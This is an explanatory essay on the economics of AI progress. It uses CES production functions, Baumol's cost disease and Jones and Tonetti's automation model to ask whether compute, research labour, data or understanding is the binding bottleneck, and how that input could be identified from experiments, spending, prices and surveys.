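# Which input limits AI progress: finding the binding bottleneck in capabilities and alignment research

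## The inputs to AI progress and what it means for one of them to bind

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, the work of researchers and the algorithms they produce, data, and some understanding of why the systems behave as they do. These inputs grow at very different speeds. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

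Whether such gaps matter depends on whether one input can substitute for another. If agents can substitute for chips, a company with plenty of agents and few chips loses little. Otherwise, the scarce input holds back all the others, and forecasting AI progress is largely a matter of forecasting that input. This also matters for policy, since a government that restricts chips changes little if chips were never what limited progress. It matters for alignment research too, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. If that research depends on an input that grows slowly, safeguards may come later than the dangers.

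People in the field call the scarce input the bottleneck. The word conflates several ideas for which economics has more exact terms.

### What goes into AI progress

The usual list of what drives AI progress has three items: algorithmic innovation, data and compute (computing power). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* listed them in 2018, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same three. Finding what limits progress requires a more detailed list, because companies use compute for quite different purposes and because researchers have to produce the algorithms.

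Training compute is the computing power that goes into a model the company will release or use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, often in small trial runs or in models that nobody outside the company sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They put the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending covers experiments and other work, such as generating synthetic training data.

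Inference compute runs models after training. Much of it serves customers. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Inference compute also runs the AI systems that now do part of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track this internal use separately, because a shift of compute towards it could be a sign that AI is taking over research work.

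Authors often write "compute" when they mean only one of these uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the word only for the inference compute that runs automated researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the compute that might hold research back is experiment compute. Both papers could therefore be right even if only one of them found a compute bottleneck.

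Research labour is the thinking and engineering that go into research, whether people or AI do it. Whitfill and Wu write it as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the available inference compute can run, assuming an AI that can fully replace a researcher. OpenAI does not yet have such an AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The human workforce is growing too. Estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) put staff growth at the leading companies at two- to threefold a year.

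This labour produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, it has risen 700-fold since 2019. Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, at predicting text now takes 1/700 of the training compute. Research therefore adds to a stock of algorithms, and AI progress has two stages. In the first, labour, experiment compute and inference compute produce algorithms. In the second, those algorithms, training compute and data produce capable models. One stage can be short of an input while the other has plenty.

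Data are the text, images and other material on which developers train models, some of it now generated by AI. Training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gains from better data are hard to separate from gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress.

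Nobody has a growth rate for scientific understanding, meaning enough knowledge of why models behave as they do to predict their behaviour in new conditions. It rarely appears in the equations as a separate input, but it multiplies the effect of other inputs. In an example from Whitfill and Wu, a company has just enough experiment compute for one full-size training run, so it can test one idea at full size. If its researchers can predict full-size results from runs a thousandth as large, the same hardware can test a thousand ideas. Understanding makes such predictions possible, but on some questions researchers have little of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the science of AI capabilities as "in its infancy", and they consider the link between an AI's abilities and the research it can do the hardest part of their own model to measure.

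### How inputs combine

A production function gives the quantity of output for any quantities of the inputs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the standard assumptions: more of an input raises output, each further unit adds less than the one before, and doubling every input doubles the output. Those assumptions leave open how well one input replaces another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, a buyer who wants the most output from a fixed budget will increase the ratio of that input to the other by σ percent.

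For left and right shoes, σ is 0, because a cheaper left shoe is no reason to buy more left shoes than right ones. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and no amount of one can make up for a scarcity of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") turns this into arithmetic. With two inputs K and L it reads

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

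Here K can stand for experiment compute, L for research labour and Y for research output. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. As σ falls to 0, the formula approaches the Leontief, or fixed-proportions, function, in which output equals the smaller of K and L. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). As σ grows without limit, it approaches a weighted sum, in which the inputs are interchangeable.

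When K = L = 1 and a = 0.5, output is 1 for any value of σ. Suppose compute then stays fixed while labour grows, as it might if AI systems supplied most of the labour.

| σ | Output at L = 10 | Output at L = 100 | Ceiling as L grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by anything from 1 to 30, depending on a single parameter.

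The row for σ = 0.5 describes, for example, a project that takes a month of researchers' work and then a month of waiting for experiments. If the researchers work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 months instead of 2, so it is 1.82 times as fast. If they work a hundred times as fast, it takes 1.01 months. The experiments still take a month, so the speed-up never reaches 2. Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic for two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, when AI improves only one of them.

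Even when compute and labour are complements, the ceiling depends heavily on σ. With K = 1 it equals a^(−σ/(1 − σ)), which for a = 0.5 gives 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. It also depends on the weight a. At σ = 0.5, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. Knowing only that compute and labour are complements is therefore enough to conclude that a ceiling exists, but not how high it is, and it may be so high that nobody reaches it for years.

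It is an open question which row describes AI research. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for capital and labour in ordinary production mostly put σ below 1. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that σ is probably higher in AI research, while Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from one way of fitting their data and roughly zero from another. Trammell and Korinek also point out that σ may not be constant. It may be high when one input is plentiful and low when the other is, so a value measured at today's quantities may no longer hold after one input grows a hundredfold.

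Inference compute can clearly substitute for some experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had AI models design machine-learning experiments and measured how efficiently each model used its experiment compute. Across four settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 used it more efficiently as it spent more inference compute on thinking. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest made it 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more total cost. The uncertainty range for that gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement, so it is a poor basis for estimating how far additional thinking could replace experiments.

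### What it means for an input to bind

The binding input is the one with the highest output elasticity at a given moment. An input's output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in that input, with the others held fixed. In the CES function the elasticity of K is aK^ρ/[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ], and the elasticities of K and L always add up to 1. In the earlier example at σ = 0.5, with K = 1 and L = 10, the elasticity is about 0.91 for compute and 0.09 for labour, so compute binds. Doubling compute would lift output from 1.82 to 3.33, while doubling labour would lift it only to 1.90.

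Binding in this sense is a matter of degree, and it shifts as quantities change. At K = L = 1 each elasticity was 0.5, so neither input was more binding than the other. Compute came to bind because labour grew past it. Forecasts therefore depend on the assumed starting point. For the same σ, a forecaster who assumes the inputs are balanced today will find a lower ceiling on what extra labour can do than one who assumes labour is scarce today.

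When inputs are substitutes, the input that binds under this definition is the abundant one. At σ = 2 and L = 10, for example, labour has an elasticity of 0.76 and compute 0.24. Another 1% of labour does help more than another 1% of compute, but "bottleneck" is the wrong word for an abundant input. An input's elasticity rises as it becomes scarcer only when σ is below 1.

The term "bottleneck" conflates three questions. One is the marginal question of which input would help most if there were 1% more of it. Another is which input sets the pace of growth in the long run. Trammell and Korinek explain that when inputs are complements, the slowest-growing one sets that pace, and it need not be the input that binds today. A company may be short of experiment compute this year but limited by its supply of good researchers a decade from now.

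Past growth can also mislead about which input binds. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb-Douglas function to five decades of AI research and estimates an output elasticity of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. By that estimate, labour was the binding input throughout. But the paper also treats Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, as the main driver of progress over those decades. Both can be true because an input's contribution to growth is its elasticity times its growth rate, so compute contributes more than labour once it grows over four times as fast. The fit is little help in predicting what happens when one input becomes very abundant, because a Cobb-Douglas function assumes σ = 1 rather than estimating it.

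A research director or a government also needs to know which shortage is cheapest to relax, and that depends on prices. At K = 1, L = 10 and σ = 0.5, a small extra unit of compute adds a hundred times as much output as an equal unit of labour. If it costs two hundred times as much, the money is better spent on labour, even though compute binds. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. At that point, with constant returns to scale, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. One input can still bind hard in such a company, even though an extra dollar spent on it adds no more output than a dollar spent on any other.

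Fixed proportions (σ = 0) are the exception. With K = 1 and L = 10, more labour adds nothing, so compute is the only input worth buying, whatever the prices, until it catches up. People usually have this single strict bottleneck in mind, but it exists only at σ = 0. At any higher value, more of the plentiful input still adds something, even if only the 0.09% in the example.

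## How a slow input comes to govern growth

A worked case shows why the slowest-growing complement ends up setting the pace for the whole, and how long that takes.

### Ten years of unequal growth

Over a short period, output growth is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their output elasticities. In the CES function with σ = 0.5, equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, both elasticities start at 0.5. If one input grows 2% a year and the other 50%, output starts out growing at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26% a year.

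That rate cannot last, because the elasticities shift. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of the slow input's elasticity to the fast input's equals the ratio of the fast input's quantity to the slow input's. This ratio rises by a factor of 1.5/1.02, or 1.47, every year. After ten years it is 47 to 1, so the slow input's elasticity is 0.98 and the fast input's is 0.02. The fast input is still growing 50% a year, but it adds only one percentage point to output growth.

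| Year | Output elasticity of the slow input | Output growth over the year | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 26% (initial rate) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 21% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 13% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 8% | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 3% | 2.39 |
| 20 | 0.9996 | 2% | 2.97 |

If both inputs had grown 2% a year, output after ten years would be only 1.22, so the fast input's extra growth has nearly doubled it. It can never do more than double it, because with these weights output cannot exceed twice the slow input. The fast input raises the level of output permanently but its growth rate only temporarily, so extrapolating from the first three years would greatly overestimate growth over the next ten.

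The boom lasts longer when σ is higher. The logarithm of the ratio between the two elasticities rises at a rate proportional to (1 − σ)/σ, which is 1 at σ = 0.5 and 0.25 at σ = 0.8. At σ = 0.8, output is still growing about 14% in the tenth year. So a forecaster can accept that growth will converge to the pace of the slowest complement and still expect a decade of very fast growth first.

### Where the argument comes from

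The economist William Baumol used this reasoning to explain why city budgets kept rising. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows in one and stays constant in the other. Manufacturing is the typical example of the growing sector and live music of the constant one, since a half-hour horn quintet always takes five musicians half an hour. Workers can move between the sectors, so wages rise in both, and concerts become ever more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this the cost disease.

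If people still insist on a fixed ratio of the two outputs, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector. The economy then grows at r/(1 + ce^(rt)), where c is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the improving one. The fraction 1/(1 + ce^(rt)) is the share of workers still in the improving sector, and it falls towards zero. With r = 4% and an even split at the start, growth falls from 2% to about 0.5% in fifty years. Baumol also shows that if buyers give up the expensive output, the stagnant sector shrinks and may vanish. A slow activity therefore holds back growth only if people cannot or will not do without it.

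In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) models how one badly done task lowers the value of a whole product. The theory is named after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather made the O-rings malfunction. In Kremer's production function, output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task. Ten tasks at 0.95 preserve about 60% of the value, while nine perfect tasks and one at 0.5 preserve 50%. Adding workers does not make up for low skill, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Kremer wanted to explain income gaps between countries, not growth over time, but his theory has the same kind of ceiling. Because no q can exceed 1, improving the other tasks cannot raise output above the limit set by the weakest one.

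Computer engineers call this argument Amdahl's law, after Amdahl's 1967 paper *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. If half of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors can at most double its speed. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl put the sequential share of real programs at about 40% and thought programmers might halve it but would probably never cut it to a third of that level, which implied a maximum speed-up of five to seven times. The limit assumes a problem of fixed size. In practice, people with bigger machines often run bigger problems, in which the sequential part takes up a smaller share of the time. Researchers can similarly reduce the effect of a bottleneck when they can choose projects that need less of the scarce input.

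*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) combines the cost disease with automation. It models the economy as a list of tasks that machines gradually take over. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the model, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over every task in both production and research. But the model takes the pace of automation as given and holds the productivity of people and machines at each task constant.

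### Jones and Tonetti's account of the past

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) drops both simplifications and fits the model to American data. Output combines many complementary tasks, with σ = 0.3. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at one task after another.

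The moment of switching adds nothing to productivity, because a firm switches exactly when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, when the task is in the hands of something that improves quickly. Jones and Tonetti therefore split the growth of total factor productivity (output growth that more capital and labour do not explain) into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement).

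Productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth, which consists of people's own improvement plus general gains unrelated to automation, was at most −0.1% a year. They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With a capital share of 0.35, this faster improvement explains essentially all the growth.

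Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had never used them for any task beyond those of 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. As in the table above, the better machines became at a fixed set of tasks, the smaller their share of income would have been, so further improvements would have added less to growth. The actual economy avoided this because machines kept taking over tasks where productivity had been growing slowly. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

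The figures are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti assumed a σ of 0.3 rather than estimating it. They chose a low value because studies of capital and labour nearly always find elasticities below 1. Those elasticities are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, since they also include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew rapidly. A complement should lose income share as it becomes abundant.

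The automation data are less reliable. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each industry's essential tasks and judge how automated each one was in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' lead over people in private business may have been as small as 0.1 points instead of 3.6. The results are less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth.

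### Unlimited software

How much richer would the economy be if software became unlimited and free? Jones and Tonetti answer with the formula for a ceiling from the previous section. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. The gain is 2% at σ = 0.5 and under 1% at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Jones (2026) still gave the figure as 2% in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

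For larger shares, the result depends much more on σ. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work that now makes up a third of the economy, again with infinite productivity. Output rises 19% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5, and it more than triples at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by only 19%. The formula gives that number at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5 output would double.

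These calculations also assume that everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. If AI does a third of the economy's work at no cost, the remaining tasks could have 1.5 times as many people and machines as before. If these were equally productive there, the 19% gain at σ = 0.3 would become about 78% (1.19 × 1.5 = 1.78). For software alone, the gain at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2% to 4%. An accountant may be less productive as an electrician, so the true gain probably lies between the lower and higher figures. It would still be a one-off gain, but when AI takes over a large share of the economy, moving people to other tasks matters as much as σ.

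Jones and Tonetti also assume, for simplicity, that AI takes over no tasks beyond the chosen ones and that cheap software does not speed up research. People who expect rapid growth care most about these two omitted effects, and Jones and Tonetti restore both in their projections.

### Projections for the coming decades

In the full model, part of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines far more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. That raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, and they model it at two speeds.

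One version continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the other, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, when machines' lead over people was 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means the equations no longer describe anything real. In the revised simulations that Jones showed in May, growth in this fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

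Whether some tasks will always require people matters greatly in the long run. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the version that extends past trends, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. A forecast of the next few decades therefore depends much more on how fast machines take over tasks than on whether they ever take over the last one.

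The results for private business have also been fairly stable between drafts. A version that Jones and Tonetti presented in January 2026 used σ = 0.5 and put income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%.

### What the critics dispute

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the work a very reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of those who expect AI to transform the economy. One of Coey's complaints is that each new idea in the model improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies have every incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back. The complementarity between tasks that creates the bottleneck also creates this incentive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports Coey's point. There, data make capital more productive, and when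 tasks are complements, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data and automation keeps advancing.

Coey also objects that the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI can improve AI only through the whole economy. The model has no digital workers either, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of slowly improving people. Coey's last objection is that parameters fitted to several decades of data may no longer hold under a technology that changes how research works. Coey does not build the alternative model and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

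A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor disputes the model's inputs. It questions the assumption that the set of tasks is fixed and that machines take very long to learn some of them. It also disputes the use of past automation rates, arguing that earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems began about a decade ago to transfer what they learn from one task to another. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show this change. The author expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones, and expects growth of 30% or more in 2040.

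Jones and Tonetti have a decent defence of using a fixed list of tasks. They define tasks broadly, such as tilling the soil, and treat new technology as a new way to do the same task, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, then with a GPS-guided tractor. They also note that adding new tasks to a list of complements could easily reduce output, because each addition is another potential weak link, so a longer list would not automatically help the optimists' case. Their case would be stronger if AI made it possible to redesign production without some of the slow tasks.

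The objection about automation rates is harder to answer with historical data. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in a single number, Φ (phi). Above 1, growth explodes; below 1, it settles at a steady rate. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output.

Φ is just under 1 at private business's automation rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks per year, and about 2 at the computer industry's 4%. At 2% it would be 1.1, so a small error in ChatGPT's estimate could decide whether the model predicts an eventual explosion. The error would make little difference for decades, though. In the January version, Φ was 1.4 and a rough formula still put the explosion 178 years away. The critics' argument therefore depends on automation becoming many times faster, which Bayesian Investor expects.

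If that happens, the model's prediction matches theirs. Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority" of weak links, and once they have, the flywheel dominates. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that in another model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor likewise thinks that Jones's model would produce the blog's forecast under the blog's assumptions. The dispute is mainly about how soon machines can do nearly everything, which σ doesn't determine. Jones and Tonetti regard their computer-industry version as an extreme case, but it only extrapolates from one industry's record up to 2017, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what general-purpose AI could do.

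### From the whole economy to AI research

AI could progress quickly even if the economy grows slowly. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that large sectors can change radically while aggregate growth stagnates. Whether AI research is one of these sectors depends on its own weak links.

The convergence result holds for any complements, so it applies to AI research too, but the speed of convergence and the eventual growth rate do not carry over. Suppose, for illustration, that research needs chips, whose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and agents, whose use doubles every month, as it recently did at OpenAI. With σ = 0.5 and equal elasticities at the start, the elasticity of chips would reach 0.98 in about half a year instead of ten years. Research output would then still grow 2.5-fold a year. A bottleneck in computing power would therefore be a far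 milder constraint than the one in Jones and Tonetti's economy, where the slow input is human labour, which improves 0.5% a year.

Their numbers should not be applied to AI research. The value σ = 0.3 comes from studies of capital and labour across the economy, and the automation rates come from industries such as farming and car making. Neither is evidence about how well extra thinking replaces experiments in an AI company.

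AI research also involves fewer kinds of work than the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. An AI company needs neither to test a new training method. Machines could therefore do nearly all of AI research long before they do nearly all the work in the economy. But when there are fewer tasks, each one matters more. If research consisted of ten equally important tasks and nine became infinitely fast, output would rise tenfold at σ = 0.5 and only 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, as long as the effort on the tenth stayed the same.

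That effort would probably change. An economy needs years to turn accountants into electricians, but an AI company can reassign its agents and computing power much sooner, so Coey's point about directing research at the bottleneck is stronger here. If experiments are the slow part, researchers can look for ways to make them smaller or to predict their results better. This raises the level of output, and it can also make the slow task improve faster, which is the only thing that raises growth in the long run.

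This may not work for some weak links. In Jones's example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. OpenAI also still leaves such judgement to people. If that judgement is essential and AI cannot supply it, research will slow towards the pace at which people's judgement improves, however many chips and agents a company has.

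## How to tell which input is binding

Company records don't directly show an input's output elasticity. Researchers have to infer how much a little more of each input would have added to output, and each method of inferring this misses different things.

### Changing one input at a time

The most direct test is to change one input, hold the others fixed and measure the output. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports such a test of compute. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran eight research projects on Nvidia's A6000 chips and then repeated them, three times each, on the much faster H100 with a matched budget. An automated reviewer's score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit, not compute. Extra compute did little for this agent, but the test did not vary experiment design, so it cannot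 show how much improving the design would have helped. The automated reviewer also rated agents' papers more generously than people did, so a drop of 0.25 means little.

*TasteVal* makes the opposite change. The model or person under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could match them with less than half the computing time. So on these tasks, better judgement can replace a good deal of experiment compute.

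The result may not carry over to a company's whole research programme, because the tasks give quick feedback and each run uses one chip for one experiment at a time. Doubling the hours on one chip allows more rounds of learning from results, which doubling the number of chips does not. The choice of output measure also matters. Models' efficiency with compute has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

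A large company is unlikely to withhold chips from randomly chosen teams as an experiment, so most evidence comes from comparing projects that already differ. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compares 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The computing resources that researchers reported explained little of how often others cited their work. But researchers choose topics with their hardware in mind, so a group with few chips can write papers that do well even if more chips would have let it do something better.

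Comparisons over time have a different weakness, because AI companies expand all their inputs at once. If compute and staff both double every year and research output doubles as well, any two elasticities that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Unmeasured inputs make the effects even harder to separate. If researchers' judgement improves while a company is hiring, a statistical model that omits judgement will overestimate the effect of adding staff. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, but company accounts often combine at least two of them.

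### The problem of equal returns

Spending is easier to observe. If a company minimises its costs and can buy every input freely, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. Epoch AI collected the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts in 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Compute therefore made up 75% of MiniMax's spending on the two inputs and 72% of Z.ai's, which would imply an elasticity of over 0.7. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* estimated it at 0.2 from five decades of AI research. Both estimates can be right only if compute's elasticity has changed, which a Cobb-Douglas function does not allow.

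The spending test works only because such a company already spends so that an extra dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. That also makes bottlenecks hard to see. At MiniMax's spending shares, 1% more compute would add about three times as much output as 1% more staff, but it would also cost about three times as much. Anyone who compared returns per dollar at such a company would find them equal and conclude that no input was scarce.

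This comparison reveals a bottleneck only where supply cannot adjust within the period studied. Suppose chips and labour each cost $1 a unit and have equal weights in a CES function with a σ of 0.5. A company with a free choice buys equal amounts. Now suppose it can get only 1 unit of chips and hires 4 units of labour. A dollar's worth of extra chips would then add as much output as $16 of extra labour. Economists call this $16 the shadow price of chips, which is what another unit is worth to the buyer, regardless of its market price.

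Spending shares are badly misleading here. Compute is only 20% of the company's spending, although its output elasticity is 0.8. Because the company could not get enough chips, the spending test would make labour appear to bind.

Which inputs are in fixed supply depends on the time period. A company can move chips from one team to another within a day, but hiring takes months and building a data centre takes longer. An industry-wide shortage can also be visible in an input's price but not inside any one company. If the world's supply of chips is fixed but every company can buy at the market price, the price rises until companies no longer want more. Each company then gets the same return per dollar from chips as from its other inputs.

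### Prices and pay

Development economists face a similar problem in working out what holds back a poor country. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, look for four signs that an input binds: its shadow price is high; investment or growth rises when more of it becomes available; firms work to get around the shortage; and businesses that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot.

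A small quantity of an input is not enough to show that it binds. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, have on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than workers in the rest of the country, which looks like a shortage of skills. But they earn 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and a gap remains even after adjusting for school quality. If skills were the binding input in Chiapas, employers there should be paying more for them.

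Prices are informative only if they reflect scarcity. Santos and Hani give the examples of interest-rate ceilings and subsidised electricity, which keep an input's price low while firms go without it. In AI, even the market price is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised rate was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the transaction price of $2.74. Rents for a given chip also tend to fall as better chips come out, even when computing power as a whole is scarce.

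High pay for researchers is also hard to interpret because it can rise simply when compute grows. In a CES function, giving each researcher more chips makes an additional researcher more valuable whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes. A company may also pay extra for what someone learned at a competitor.

The camels and hippos sign suggests another interpretation of the language-processing papers. Projects that use little compute may do well because compute matters little, or because it is so scarce that many good researchers have specialised in working with little of it. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

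Because σ describes how buyers respond to relative prices, economists can also estimate it by regressing the logarithm of the ratio between two inputs on the logarithm of their relative price. The size of the slope is σ. This again assumes that companies can buy freely. If suppliers ration chips, the ratio depends on deliveries rather than on what the company would have chosen.

Pay and chips per researcher could also rise together without either causing the other, for example if a discovery made researchers more productive, which raised their pay and let each of them use more chips. Whitfill and Wu, who ran this regression on four AI companies, tried to rule that out by using only the differences in pay that came from local wage levels. Even with a reliable σ, we would still need data on quantities and weights to identify the binding input.

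### Researchers' own reports

Interviews can reveal bottlenecks that nobody has measured. Researchers mentioned a possible constraint on automated research in 16 of the transcripts in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in 5. Two researchers thought AI would easily generate plenty of ideas but have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. These counts are weak evidence of which constraint matters most, because researchers notice when they are waiting for chips but not when everyone has missed a better experiment.

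Many surveys ask instead how much AI helps, and the answer depends on which tasks people have in mind. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, distinguishes three measures in its 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI speeds up the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the work they choose to do now that they have it. Uplift in value compares the worth of everything they produce with and without AI.

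In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each piece of code takes, and the engineer still spends half the day on code, producing eight pieces. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code, it has risen by 41%.

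The gap widens as AI gets better. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new tasks and 124% in value. Uplift in value always lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The figure for old tasks leaves out the gain from switching to work that has become faster, while the figure for new tasks includes work that nobody would have done when it took longer.

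That second error has no upper limit. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them much less work. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app now takes minutes instead of months, but none was ever worth months of work.

Estimates based on time shares can go wrong in the same way. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by the logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR suspects this is too high, because people may have shifted towards the requests that Claude handles fastest, and the rest of their work in the same category may have sped up much less.

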